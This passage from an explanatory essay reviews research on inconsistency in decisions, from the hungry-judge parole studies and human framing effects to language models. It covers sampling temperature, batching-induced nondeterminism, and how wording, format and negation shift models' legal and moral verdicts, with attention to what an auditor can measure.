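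Danziger and colleagues suggest that making decisions wears judges down, and that they then choose the easier option of leaving a prisoner where he is. Consistent with this, favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones), and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. But the researchers did not measure fatigue or mood, and since the judges ate during every break, the data can't separate the effects of food and rest.

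The published graph also makes the fall look steeper than it was for most prisoners. It covers the first 95 percent of the cases in each session. Over the first 80 percent, the drop is about 45 points, according to the paper's supplement.

Unlike the fingerprint study, which repeated the same cases, this one compares prisoners who came before a judge early with different prisoners who came late. It treats the gap between them as occasion noise, which is valid only if the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits.

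Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, challenged this assumption. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including attorneys and a panel judge, and obtained data on 227 further decisions. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger's team replied that the downward trend remained after they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. However, they did not report whether the trend was still as large, and it probably wasn't.

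A second objection applies even if the order of cases is random. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulates a judge who makes no errors and never tires, but has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to finish before the break, she leaves it for the next session. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases she puts off are disproportionately ones she will grant.

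With 15 minutes left, she can start almost any case. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. About 36 percent of all cases are favourable, so among the cases that still fit, the favourable share is:

(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13 percent

The long cases she postponed then open the next session, which helps explain why the rate jumps after a break. The simulated graph looks much like the real one, even though every simulated prisoner gets the same decision he would have got at any other hour.

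A weakness of Glöckner's explanation is that it requires the judge to guess how long a case will take. Danziger and colleagues report that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner answers that surface features, such as the thickness of a file, might be enough for a guess. When he removed this foresight from his simulation, it still produced a drop of roughly 15 points, but only if he also trimmed the last 5 percent of each session, as the original graph did, and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before it.

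The size of the effect is itself a reason for doubt. Glöckner converts the fall into a standardised difference (*d*), the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and gets 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. A replication of the mental-depletion effect by 23 laboratories found a *d* of 0.04. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that an effect as large as the parole one can't plausibly have a psychological cause. His argument counts against hunger and fatigue, but the way the hearings were organised could still explain the effect.

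Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole setting again with new data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, a discussion paper by Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), examined 804 rulings and found that the chance of parole fell from about 60 percent to around 30. The decline persisted both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and eleven other recorded features of the cases were balanced across positions in the queue. The researchers also tested several predictions of Glöckner's account and found little support for it as the main explanation.

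This is a better test than the first one, though not an impartial one, because the paper's main result, on whether early release reduces reoffending, also requires the order of cases to be arbitrary. The two papers explain the order differently. In the 2011 paper, it depended almost entirely on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. In the 2025 paper, officials say that the prison service set it at random, and only about 40 percent of the prisoners had a lawyer.

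The studies also handled postponements differently. Danziger and colleagues counted them as rejections, and they made up 48 percent of the rejections. Meier and colleagues left out 779 cases that the judge had postponed for administrative reasons. If judges were more likely to postpone cases just before lunch, counting postponements as rejections would have exaggerated the fall in favorable rulings that Danziger and colleagues reported.

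The decline within sessions is probably real, but it is about half the size originally reported and has no established cause. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks, which should help if judges are tired. If judges are just saving the long cases for after lunch, extra breaks would change the order of cases but not the number of people released.

The evidence that time of day affects decisions is stronger for prescribing, and the size of the effect is more believable. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues examined more than 21,000 primary care visits for respiratory infections in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (2014). After they adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of a prescription were 26 percent higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. That would raise a 40 percent chance to about 46 percent. Patients aren't assigned to appointment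 times at random, so some difference between early and late patients may remain.

Doctors prescribe more late in a session, while judges grant less. Both may be choosing the easier option, since writing a prescription is often quicker than explaining to a patient why he doesn't need one. But an outsider could use this theory to predict decisions only after working out which option is easier. In a grants office it could be either, since a tired clerk might refuse a late form because the rule requires it, or accept it to get the applicant out of the room.

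Some findings in this area have not held up. One widely cited study found that US immigration judges were less lenient on hot days. In 2022 the law professor Holger Spamann reported that the effect disappeared when he corrected errors in the data and added more cases.

### Leaning against the last decision

A person's decision can also depend on the previous case. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that US asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were less likely to decide a case one way if they had just decided the previous one that way. They attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that streaks rarely happen by chance. A judge who has granted three claims in a row may feel that a refusal is due, and look harder for a reason to refuse the fourth.

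The previous decision has a small effect on the next one. An asylum judge was up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after granting the previous one, and the researchers estimate that the order of cases alone reversed about 2 percent of asylum decisions. Cameras record where each baseball pitch crosses the plate, so the researchers could also check whether umpires' calls were correct. The tendency to avoid repeating a decision was stronger among less experienced and more moderate decision-makers, after longer streaks, and when accuracy earned people less.

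Chen and colleagues can't completely rule out contrast as another explanation. A middling claim may look weak right after a very strong one. An auditor could try to tell the two explanations apart by looking at how strong the previous case was as well as its outcome. If contrast is responsible, a narrow win should lower the next applicant's chances less than an overwhelming win.

The Israeli parole judges showed the opposite pattern. The more requests a judge had granted so far that day, the more likely he was to grant the next, even after Danziger and colleagues controlled for the legal features of the cases. This may reflect the order of the cases rather than the judges' psychology. If prisoners from one prison appear together, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees suggested, neighbouring cases may be similar in ways that nobody recorded.

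A lawyer who knew only that the last applicant had won therefore could not tell whether that would help or hurt the next applicant. The direction of the time-of-day effect also varies from court to court. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges who were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants than to later ones, the reverse of the parole pattern.

### Same case, different words

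Hearing officers may also react to how a case is put to them. In a 1981 experiment, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. The certain result was chosen by 72 percent when it was described as 200 people being saved, and by 22 percent when the same result was described as 400 people dying.

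Each student saw only one version, so the experiment can't show which students would have switched, but it does give a minimum for how many. If 72 percent choose an option under one wording and 22 percent under the other, at least 50 percent would change their answer with the wording. The true share could be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Most wording effects on moral judgments are much weaker. Kelsey McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments for *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). In studies that showed different people different versions, the average *d* was 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. With a *d* of 0.22, if one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who read the more favourable wording would give the more favourable judgment about 56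 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if wording made no difference.

The psychologist Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tested whether professional philosophers resist such effects. They gave the philosophers pairs of well-known dilemmas in different orders. In one such dilemma, a runaway rail car will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In its counterpart, the only way to stop the car is to push a man into its path. People who read about the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

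*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that order effects were about as large in philosophers as in other academics and people outside universities. A 2015 follow-up added a version of the disease problem and found the same for wording. Neither asking participants to stop and consider other ways of describing the case nor expertise on the issue reduced these effects.

The order of the dilemmas also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. That matters for exceptions because a decision-maker may work out a principle from the first case he sees and then apply it to everyone who follows. A clerk whose first late applicant had been in hospital might settle on a rule about illness, while one whose first late applicant had a flooded house might settle on a rule about bad luck. Each clerk would look consistent from then on. An auditor would find pattern noise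 between them but would have no reason to suspect that the order of their first week's files had caused it.

These experiments used invented dilemmas in which nothing was at stake, and the philosophers had no precedents or colleagues to consult. Officials who handle the same type of case every day may judge more consistently.

### What an auditor can recover

Testing a person for any of this is hard because the person remembers. If an auditor shows a clerk a neighbour's late form on Monday and an otherwise identical one from a stranger on Tuesday, the clerk will probably notice the similarity and take care to treat them alike. Using different clerks for the two versions avoids this, but it shows only how the group's decisions change. Waiting for a clerk to forget takes months, and by then he may have genuinely changed his mind.

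Forgetting has surprisingly little effect on how consistently examiners judge fingerprints. Before comparing two prints, examiners decide whether the crime-scene print is good enough to identify anyone. They made the same decision again 92.2 percent of the time after a few days and 89.7 percent of the time after seven months, so most of the inconsistency appeared within the first week. A file about a woman in hospital is easier to remember than a smudged print, so retests that use stories may make people look more consistent than they are.

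The other limit is that 25 retests per examiner are enough to describe the 72 examiners as a group but too few to show much about any one of them. An examiner whose true repeat rate is 90 percent could, by chance, score anywhere from about 78 to 100 percent on 25 retests. An auditor would need roughly 900 cases, each judged twice, to estimate his rate to within about two points.

Auditors can more easily detect influences that leave a record. An office can automatically log the hour of each decision, the case's position in the queue, the time since the last break and the previous decision. If it also randomizes the order of cases, much as courts randomly assign judges, comparing early and late applicants becomes a fair test of whether the hour affects decisions.

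Mood and hunger leave no such trace. Researchers sometimes use substitutes such as whether a judge's old college has just lost a football match, but these work only on average, over many judges and matches. Asking the people involved is unlikely to help. Danziger and colleagues asked 16 parole board members to choose among three possible relations between the order of cases and the rulings. Fifteen chose "no relation", and the other chose a rise over the session.

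Measuring how much an influence changes decisions overall does not show which people it harmed. In the newer parole figures, 60 percent of prisoners are released at the start of a session and 30 percent at the end. If we take these figures at face value and assume that a late slot never helps anyone, then of every 100 prisoners heard late, 70 stay in prison, and 30 of those 70 would have been released if heard first. An auditor could give the parole board that number but could not identify which of the 70 would have been released.

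## What happens when one model is asked the same question many times

An auditor can submit the woman's late form to a language model a thousand times, each in a fresh conversation, and count the verdicts. The verdicts may differ because of how a model produces an answer.

### From weights to a verdict

The model combines its weights with numbers that stand for the prompt, and the result is a score for every word or word fragment it knows. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities, with T as the temperature:

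probability of a word = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all words

The program then draws one word at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose the grants office asks for a one-word verdict, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "grant" a probability of 60 percent and "refuse" 40 percent. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Changing the temperature raises the odds to the power of 1/T, with these results:

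| Temperature | Odds of "grant" | Probability of "grant" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the program simply takes the likeliest word.

Lowering the temperature makes the verdicts more uniform without making the case any clearer. At temperature zero, a file that the model gives a 51 percent chance of "grant" and a file that it gives a 99 percent chance both come out as "grant" almost every time, so an auditor can't tell which was close by rerunning them. A tiny change in the scores is enough to reverse the first verdict but not the second.

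Models usually write out some reasoning before the verdict, which gives chance more places to act. Say the model opens by discussing the deadline 60 percent of the time and the hospital stay 40 percent of the time. Whichever opening it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes everything that follows. If the deadline opening leads to a grant 45 percent of the time and the hospital opening 90 percent of the time, the overall grant rate is:

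0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 63 percent

At temperature zero the model picks the most likely next word at each step, and it always opens with the deadline. If the only choice left after that is between "grant" and "refuse", it always refuses. The same model with the same file grants the request 63 percent of the time at the other setting, because picking the most likely word at each step does not necessarily lead to the most likely conclusion.

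That may be why removing randomness did not help the models used as judges in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025). Three open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) checked whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. For all three, the majority verdict of three runs with sampling matched the human labels better than a run without sampling, by 1.4 to 3 percentage points.

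### Temperature zero still varies

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the 992 diverged many more times after that.

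Since the program always took the most likely word, the ranking of two nearly tied words must have changed between runs. Rounding is part of the cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first and then 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240.

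Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that a model's answers vary because graphics chips do many sums at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Its researchers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a chip a thousand times and got exactly the same result each time. They argue that no part of a language model's computation of the next word depends on which sum finishes first.

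They attribute the variation to how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group depends on how busy the service is. The software splits its sums differently depending on the group's size, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names group size as the largest source of the variation, but it builds on the same work, so it is not independent confirmation.

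The decision in a close case may therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. The same set of requests always produces the same output, so an operator who had logged every request could in principle replay the decision, but the applicant and an outside auditor have no such log.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the group size, and all thousand answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with the fix and 42 after tuning. LMSYS has built a version of the fix into SGLang, an open-source program for running models. An office that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get identical answers, though more slowly.

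An office that uses a commercial AI service can't change the server's software. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) calls it virtually impossible to make top models consistent under current conditions, and suggests that some companies may not want to, since customers may like the variation for creative writing. The first claim is too pessimistic about the engineering, at least for open models, but the second seems right.

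Identical answers to repeated questions would help an auditor most in paired tests, which compare a model's verdicts on two versions of a file. Any difference between the verdicts would have to come from the change in the file, but the test would not show that the model was right to react to that change.

### Five hundred split decisions

How much this variation matters for decisions depends on how often it changes the verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 cases that had split a panel of US federal appeal judges two to one. They had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. They then asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win,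 putting each case to each model twenty times at temperature zero.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of its twenty answers differs from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

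These figures are the share of questions with unstable answers, not the flip rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers to the same question disagree. That chance is 10 percent if the twenty answers split 19 to 1 and about 53 percent if they split 10 to 10. GPT-4o's flip rate must lie between about 4 percent, if all its unstable questions split 19 to 1, and 23 percent, if they all split evenly. It is probably nearer the lower end, because many of its unstable questions were nearly unanimous. The count of unstable questions also rises with the number of runs, since a model that gives the rarer answer once in a hundred tries has only an 18 percent chance of giving it at least once in twenty.

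The study's questions were hard by design, so the results have limited relevance to routine files. They are more relevant to exceptions, which also tend to be hard cases. The models largely wavered on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Whether a case is close for one model is therefore a poor guide to whether it is close for another, which makes exceptions harder to predict.

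A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers that the same model gave to the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in them. In one case about limits on commercial speech, the law allowed a restriction only if it was no broader than necessary, and the models concluded in some runs that the restriction met this test and in others that it didn't. An auditor who read only one answer would have found nothing wrong with it.

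Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent of the three models, but it agreed with the court only 53 percent of the time, slightly more often than a coin flip would. The judges had disagreed with one another on these cases.

### A thousand runs per task

The later study in the National Law Review ran each task a thousand times, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 under settings meant to maximise consistency. Its full version is apparently *Stochastic Justice*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentioned *Stochastic Justice* in April 2026 as a recent article on inconsistency.

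On complex tasks, the best model was consistent 57 percent of the time. The models scored 97 to 100 percent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge. When they had to apply the law to new facts, they scored 17 to 61 percent on complex tasks and 62 to 92 percent on simpler ones. When they had to find and cite authorities, they scored below 26 percent on complex tasks and 21 to 75 percent on simpler ones. The summary doesn't explain how the 57 percent figure was calculated, given that one model reached 61 percent when applying the law on complex tasks.

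Two answers counted as consistent only if they agreed in both reasoning and outcome. Two answers that approved the same grant for different reasons would count as inconsistent, so the 57 percent figure probably overstates how often the outcome changes. Complex tasks also had more and longer parts. If a task has five parts and answers are consistent on each part 90 percent of the time, independently, they are consistent on the whole task only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). That would explain why the National Law Review advises lawyers to split long questions into short ones.

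Still, the gap between multiple choice and legal analysis is large, and it matters for exceptions because a decision on "good cause" looks more like legal analysis than like a multiple-choice question. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found something similar with vague standards. Five models each graded a company chatbot's answers ten times, and their scores varied more for completeness than for relevance or accuracy. Setting the temperature to zero made the two GPT models steadier and almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it barely helped the two Claude models.

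A model asked the same question many times often gives the same short verdict. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, Claude 3.5 picked the same winner in all twenty runs for most questions. Jotwell quotes the law professor Lee Peoples, who tested models in 2024, as claiming that researchers who repeat a prompt will never get the same response, but this is roughly true only of the wording of long answers.

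### Counting rare exceptions

Because repeated runs don't influence one another, an auditor can estimate a model's exception rate by counting the exceptions. If the model waives a deadline in 12 of 300 runs, the estimate is 4 percent, and the true rate probably lies between about 2 and 7 percent.

If a model makes no exceptions in 300 runs, an auditor can conclude, at the usual 95 percent standard, only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. A model that makes an exception 1 percent of the time still has about a 4.9 percent chance (0.99^300) of making none in 300 runs. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still compatible with no exceptions in n runs is about 3 ÷ n. A model that passed the 300-run audit could therefore make nearly 10,000 exceptions if the office handles a million requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million runs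 without an exception.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the requests. Running one file 300 times shows how the model treats that file. To learn about the million requests, the auditor has to draw 300 files at random from the real caseload, and even then the sample can miss a rare trigger. If one file in 500 contains a phrase that always produces a waiver, a random sample of 300 files has a 55 percent chance of including none of them, and in that case rerunning the sampled files will never reveal the phrase.

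High agreement between runs can also mislead, because verdicts that are nearly all refusals will often match by chance, as with the Texas magistrates. By Haldar and Hockenmaier's arithmetic, a model that granted waivers to a random 5 percent of applicants would give the same verdict in two runs about 90 percent of the time. An auditor should measure what share of the cases granted an exception on the first run get one again, which would be 5 percent for this random model.

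This is also why Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly ask for 0.8. The most consistent model they tested, Qwen 3, scored 0.79 on the summaries but only 0.56 when it had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie. It gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3 percent of those comparisons.

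### Never tired, but not always steady

Software doesn't get tired or hungry, so its answers don't drift for those reasons. If requests are separate, the same model handles the first and the thousandth, unless the provider updates it in between.

Decisions made in one long conversation can affect each other. If a clerk pastes forty files into it one after another, the model's weights stay the same, but the prompt for the fortieth file also contains the other thirty-nine and their verdicts, and the model computes its answer from all of it. A waiver near the start could make later waivers more or less likely, much as asylum judges' previous decisions affected their next ones.

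A model's verdicts may therefore drift over a conversation even though its weights are fixed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme provide only weak, indirect evidence of this. They found that Gemini 1.5 was slightly less stable on longer questions, but the other two models showed no such link. Their longest question had 963 words, far fewer than forty grant files. An auditor can test for drift directly by submitting the same file many times as the first in a conversation and many times as the fortieth, then comparing the two exception rates.

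The office can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each file, but then the model has no precedents to follow. A clerk who remembers waiving the deadline for one hospital patient may feel bound to waive it for the next. A model without that history decides each file independently, so when a case is close, two patients in identical circumstances can get different answers on the same morning.

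A model's answers might vary with the time of day, because servers are busier at some hours than others and the load affects rounding in the model's calculations. There is no obvious reason why a heavier load would make refusals more likely, so this is unlikely to produce anything like the fall in parole approvals before lunch.

### Does the variation have a trigger?

The National Law Review argues that human and AI inconsistency differ in kind, because human inconsistency follows identifiable patterns tied to physical and psychological factors, while AI inconsistency is random noise "without discernible triggers".

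The variation looks random partly because of the study's design. When a researcher submits the same prompt a thousand times, nothing in the input changes that could trigger a different answer. Researchers who do change the input find triggers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing only the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text could lead models to wildly different conclusions. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a study in which models lacked the natural variability of human decisions but often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in the situation.

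The human half of the comparison is also weak. The National Law Review's example, the correlation between judges' political views and their decisions, shows a difference between judges. The model's figure measures how much one decider varies from run to run, and the human equivalent is a retest like the one given to fingerprint examiners. Those examiners changed about a tenth of their firm conclusions, and nobody identified a mood or time of day that explained the changes. Where researchers have proposed a trigger, as with the parole judges, they disagree about what it was.

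The argument does hold for an identical file under identical settings. Nothing about the applicant explains why one run granted and another refused, so a refusal is bad luck rather than favouritism. This random variation is also the easiest kind to reduce. If a model grants a file 70 percent of the time, the majority of three runs will grant it 78 percent of the time, and more runs will bring the figure closer to 100. More runs won't help on a file that splits 50–50. They also won't help if the verdict depends on the format of the question, because every run in the vote will use the same format.

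## How wording, framing and option order move a model's moral verdicts

Rerunning an unchanged case file shows how much of a model's variation is chance. In an office the text varies too, because two applicants with the same bad luck will describe it differently and two offices with the same rule will word their instructions differently. To measure how this affects verdicts, researchers keep the facts of a case fixed, change how the case is described or how the question is asked, and compare how often the verdict flips with how often it flips on unchanged reruns.

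### One quarrel, twelve versions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests models' moral verdicts on everyday disputes. The study used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models then judged, for every version, whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether the post gave too little information to decide. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all of them kept the central conflict.

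Three of the rewrites were surface edits that cut a background sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant detail. Two changed the point of view, one by retelling the post in the third person and the other by rewriting it as a first-person dilemma without the forum's slang. The other six were persuasion cues, single sentences meant to make the narrator look better or worse.

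Each model also judged every original post three times, and the majority verdict served as the reference. The table shows how often the verdict on an edited post differed from the reference. The last column shows how often the three verdicts on an original post did not all agree.

| | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Unchanged runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
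| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as the noise floor and conclude that surface edits change verdicts about as often as chance does. But that floor is too high for this comparison, so surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. The other columns compare one verdict with a majority of three, and when three unchanged runs split two to one, only one of them differs from the majority. If a post's verdict varies between two options, the comparable floor is between one third and two thirds of the published one, or roughly 3 to 5.5 percent. For GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models, the 7.3 percent rate for surface edits is well above even the published floor.

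Point-of-view edits changed verdicts at rates above all of these floors. The third-person version changed 27.3 percent of verdicts and the first-person version changed 21.3 percent. The first-person figure is surprising because the narrator stays the same. In one example, the edit only changed "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

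The question may explain part of the 24.3 percent, because the prompts in the paper's appendix use different answer labels for the reframed posts. On the forum, the label for an innocent narrator also means that the other party is to blame, while in one of the first-person prompts it means only that the narrator is not in the wrong. The figure therefore combines the effects of changing the narrator, genre and labels, which the study can't separate.

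### What narrators write about themselves

The most effective persuasion cue was a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", which raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. A sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong was meant to help him, but it raised that share by 1.9 points.

In one post that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave to four models, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of tea. Caffeine makes her anxious, so he asks if she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, and Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic".

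One reply is that a sentence like this carries moral information. A man who insists he did nothing wrong may be less likely to apologise, and human judges weigh remorse too. "This isn't the first time" is a fact about his conduct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept this about the persuasion cues, and add that even a change of narrator can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems. The reply is convincing for the persuasion cues, but it does not apply to details about the weather, and it hardly applies to replacing "AITA" with "Am I at fault".

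Even a cue that deserves some weight can make exceptions hard to foresee. The woman with the hospital letter might write that she should have planned better, while another late applicant writes that anyone would have done the same. This difference in tone may decide which of them gets a grant, and neither could know which tone helps.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to rule this reply out by rewriting cases so that only the emphasis changed. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a post unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. They tested three small open models on moral dilemmas, medical triage, conflicts between social roles and US Supreme Court cases. Value-laden retellings flipped 36 to 47 percent of decisions, depending on the model, while plain paraphrases flipped 18 to 21.5 percent. In the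 Supreme Court cases, where the model had to rule for one side, the retellings flipped 40 to 49 percent.

These rates show how far wording can push a small model, but they overestimate the effect of ordinary variation in wording, because Hwang and colleagues first recorded each model's choice and then slanted the retelling toward the other option. The retelling probably also changed the facts, since "unsafe for people" is a claim about what the post does. The finding that holds up best against both objections is that describing an option more vividly flipped no more decisions on average than a plain paraphrase did, even though the researchers had applied the vivid wording to the option the model had rejected.

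### Changing only the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for a verdict. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then an explanation, and in another it explained first. A third format moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate block of text that normally holds an operator's instructions. On 100 unedited posts, explaining first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts and moving the instructions changed 22.5 percent. About 35 percent of verdicts differed across the three formats.

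A fourth, free-text format gave the model the bare post with no instructions, and a classifier model sorted its reply into one of the five verdicts. These verdicts differed from those in the standard format 55 percent of the time. According to the abstract, only 35.7 percent of cases got the same verdict "across all three protocols". The three protocols apparently include the free-text format, since the three structured formats agreed with one another on about 65 percent of the unedited posts.

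The free-text figures depend on a classifier that agreed with two human raters on only 48 and 56 percent of replies. It labeled 40 percent of replies as containing no verdict, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the raters. It was much more accurate on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. Replies blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases in the standard format and 9.2 percent in free text. A person who types a quarrel into a chatbot is therefore much less likely to be blamed than one whose story is submitted in a format that requires a verdict.

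Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything else they varied, but their sample exaggerates the difference. For the format tests, they drew equal numbers of cases from four verdict categories. In the full set, 56 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts changed least by far. Verdicts in the smaller sample would presumably also flip more often when the same prompt was rerun unchanged.

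*Not ready for the bench* found the same effect with questions about legal texts, so it is not limited to judgments of blame. A grants office makes a similar choice when it decides whether the model will pick "grant" or "refuse" from a list, draft a letter, or write a memo that ends in a recommendation. That choice could change who gets a waiver, even if the person designing the form thinks of it as layout.

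### Why close cases flip

After the edits to the story, verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9 percent of the time, and verdicts that blamed the narrator flipped 29.8 percent of the time. Verdicts that blamed everyone, or no one, flipped about half the time. These rates would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18 percent, but the reported overall rate is 12.4 percent. The two sets of figures therefore can't be averages over the same verdicts, and the ranking of the categories is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

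A rewording can shift a model's odds by the same factor in every case but change the likelier verdict only in cases that were already close. Suppose it doubles the odds of "grant" over "refuse". A 95 percent chance of "grant" rises to about 97 percent, and a 5 percent chance rises to about 10, so the likelier verdict stays the same in both cases. A 40 percent chance rises to 57, and the likelier verdict changes from "refuse" to "grant".

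Posts whose verdicts varied more across reruns were also more likely to get a different verdict when edited. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unedited posts fifteen times each and scored the spread of verdicts from 0, if they were all the same, to 1, if they were evenly divided among the five options. For a post with a score near 0.05, the chance that an edit would flip its verdict was 15 to 25 percent, depending on the model. At a score of 0.4, it was 35 to 55 percent. The paper gives the correlation between spread and flips as 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract but 0.23 to 0.49 in the results, though it is positive in both.

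This makes exceptions harder to predict, because the files that people seriously consider for a waiver are mostly close cases. A flip rate measured over the whole caseload will therefore understate the flip rate among possible exceptions, perhaps by a lot.

### A preference for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice changed when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice.

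A model with a strong bias toward answering "no" can reverse its decision when the question is reworded. If a grants office asks, "Should we waive the deadline for this applicant?", the model answers "no" and she loses her grant. If the office asks, "Should we enforce the deadline against this applicant?", the model again answers "no" and she gets the grant.

The outcome that a preference for inaction favors depends on the default. Inaction enforces the rule if a clerk has to override the computer to accept a late form, but it pays the late applicant if the computer pays every form unless a clerk blocks it. A preference for answering "no" can reinforce the preference for inaction. Both favor answering "no" to "Should we override the computer?" and to "Should we block this payment?", but the first "no" refuses the applicant and the second pays her.

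Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, ran a similar test with negation on sixteen models and fourteen dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". They counted agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second as endorsing the robbery. By this count, the American commercial models endorsed it 40 percent of the time when given the first statement and 98 percent when given the second, because they usually disagreed with the first statement and almost always disagreed with the second.

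If a model answers coherently, its rates of agreement with the two opposing statements add up to 100 percent. Across all fourteen dilemmas, the total was about 46 percent for four small open models, 92 percent for the American commercial models and 116 percent for a group of Chinese models. The small models strongly favored disagreeing, the American models leaned slightly the same way, and the Chinese group leaned slightly toward agreeing.

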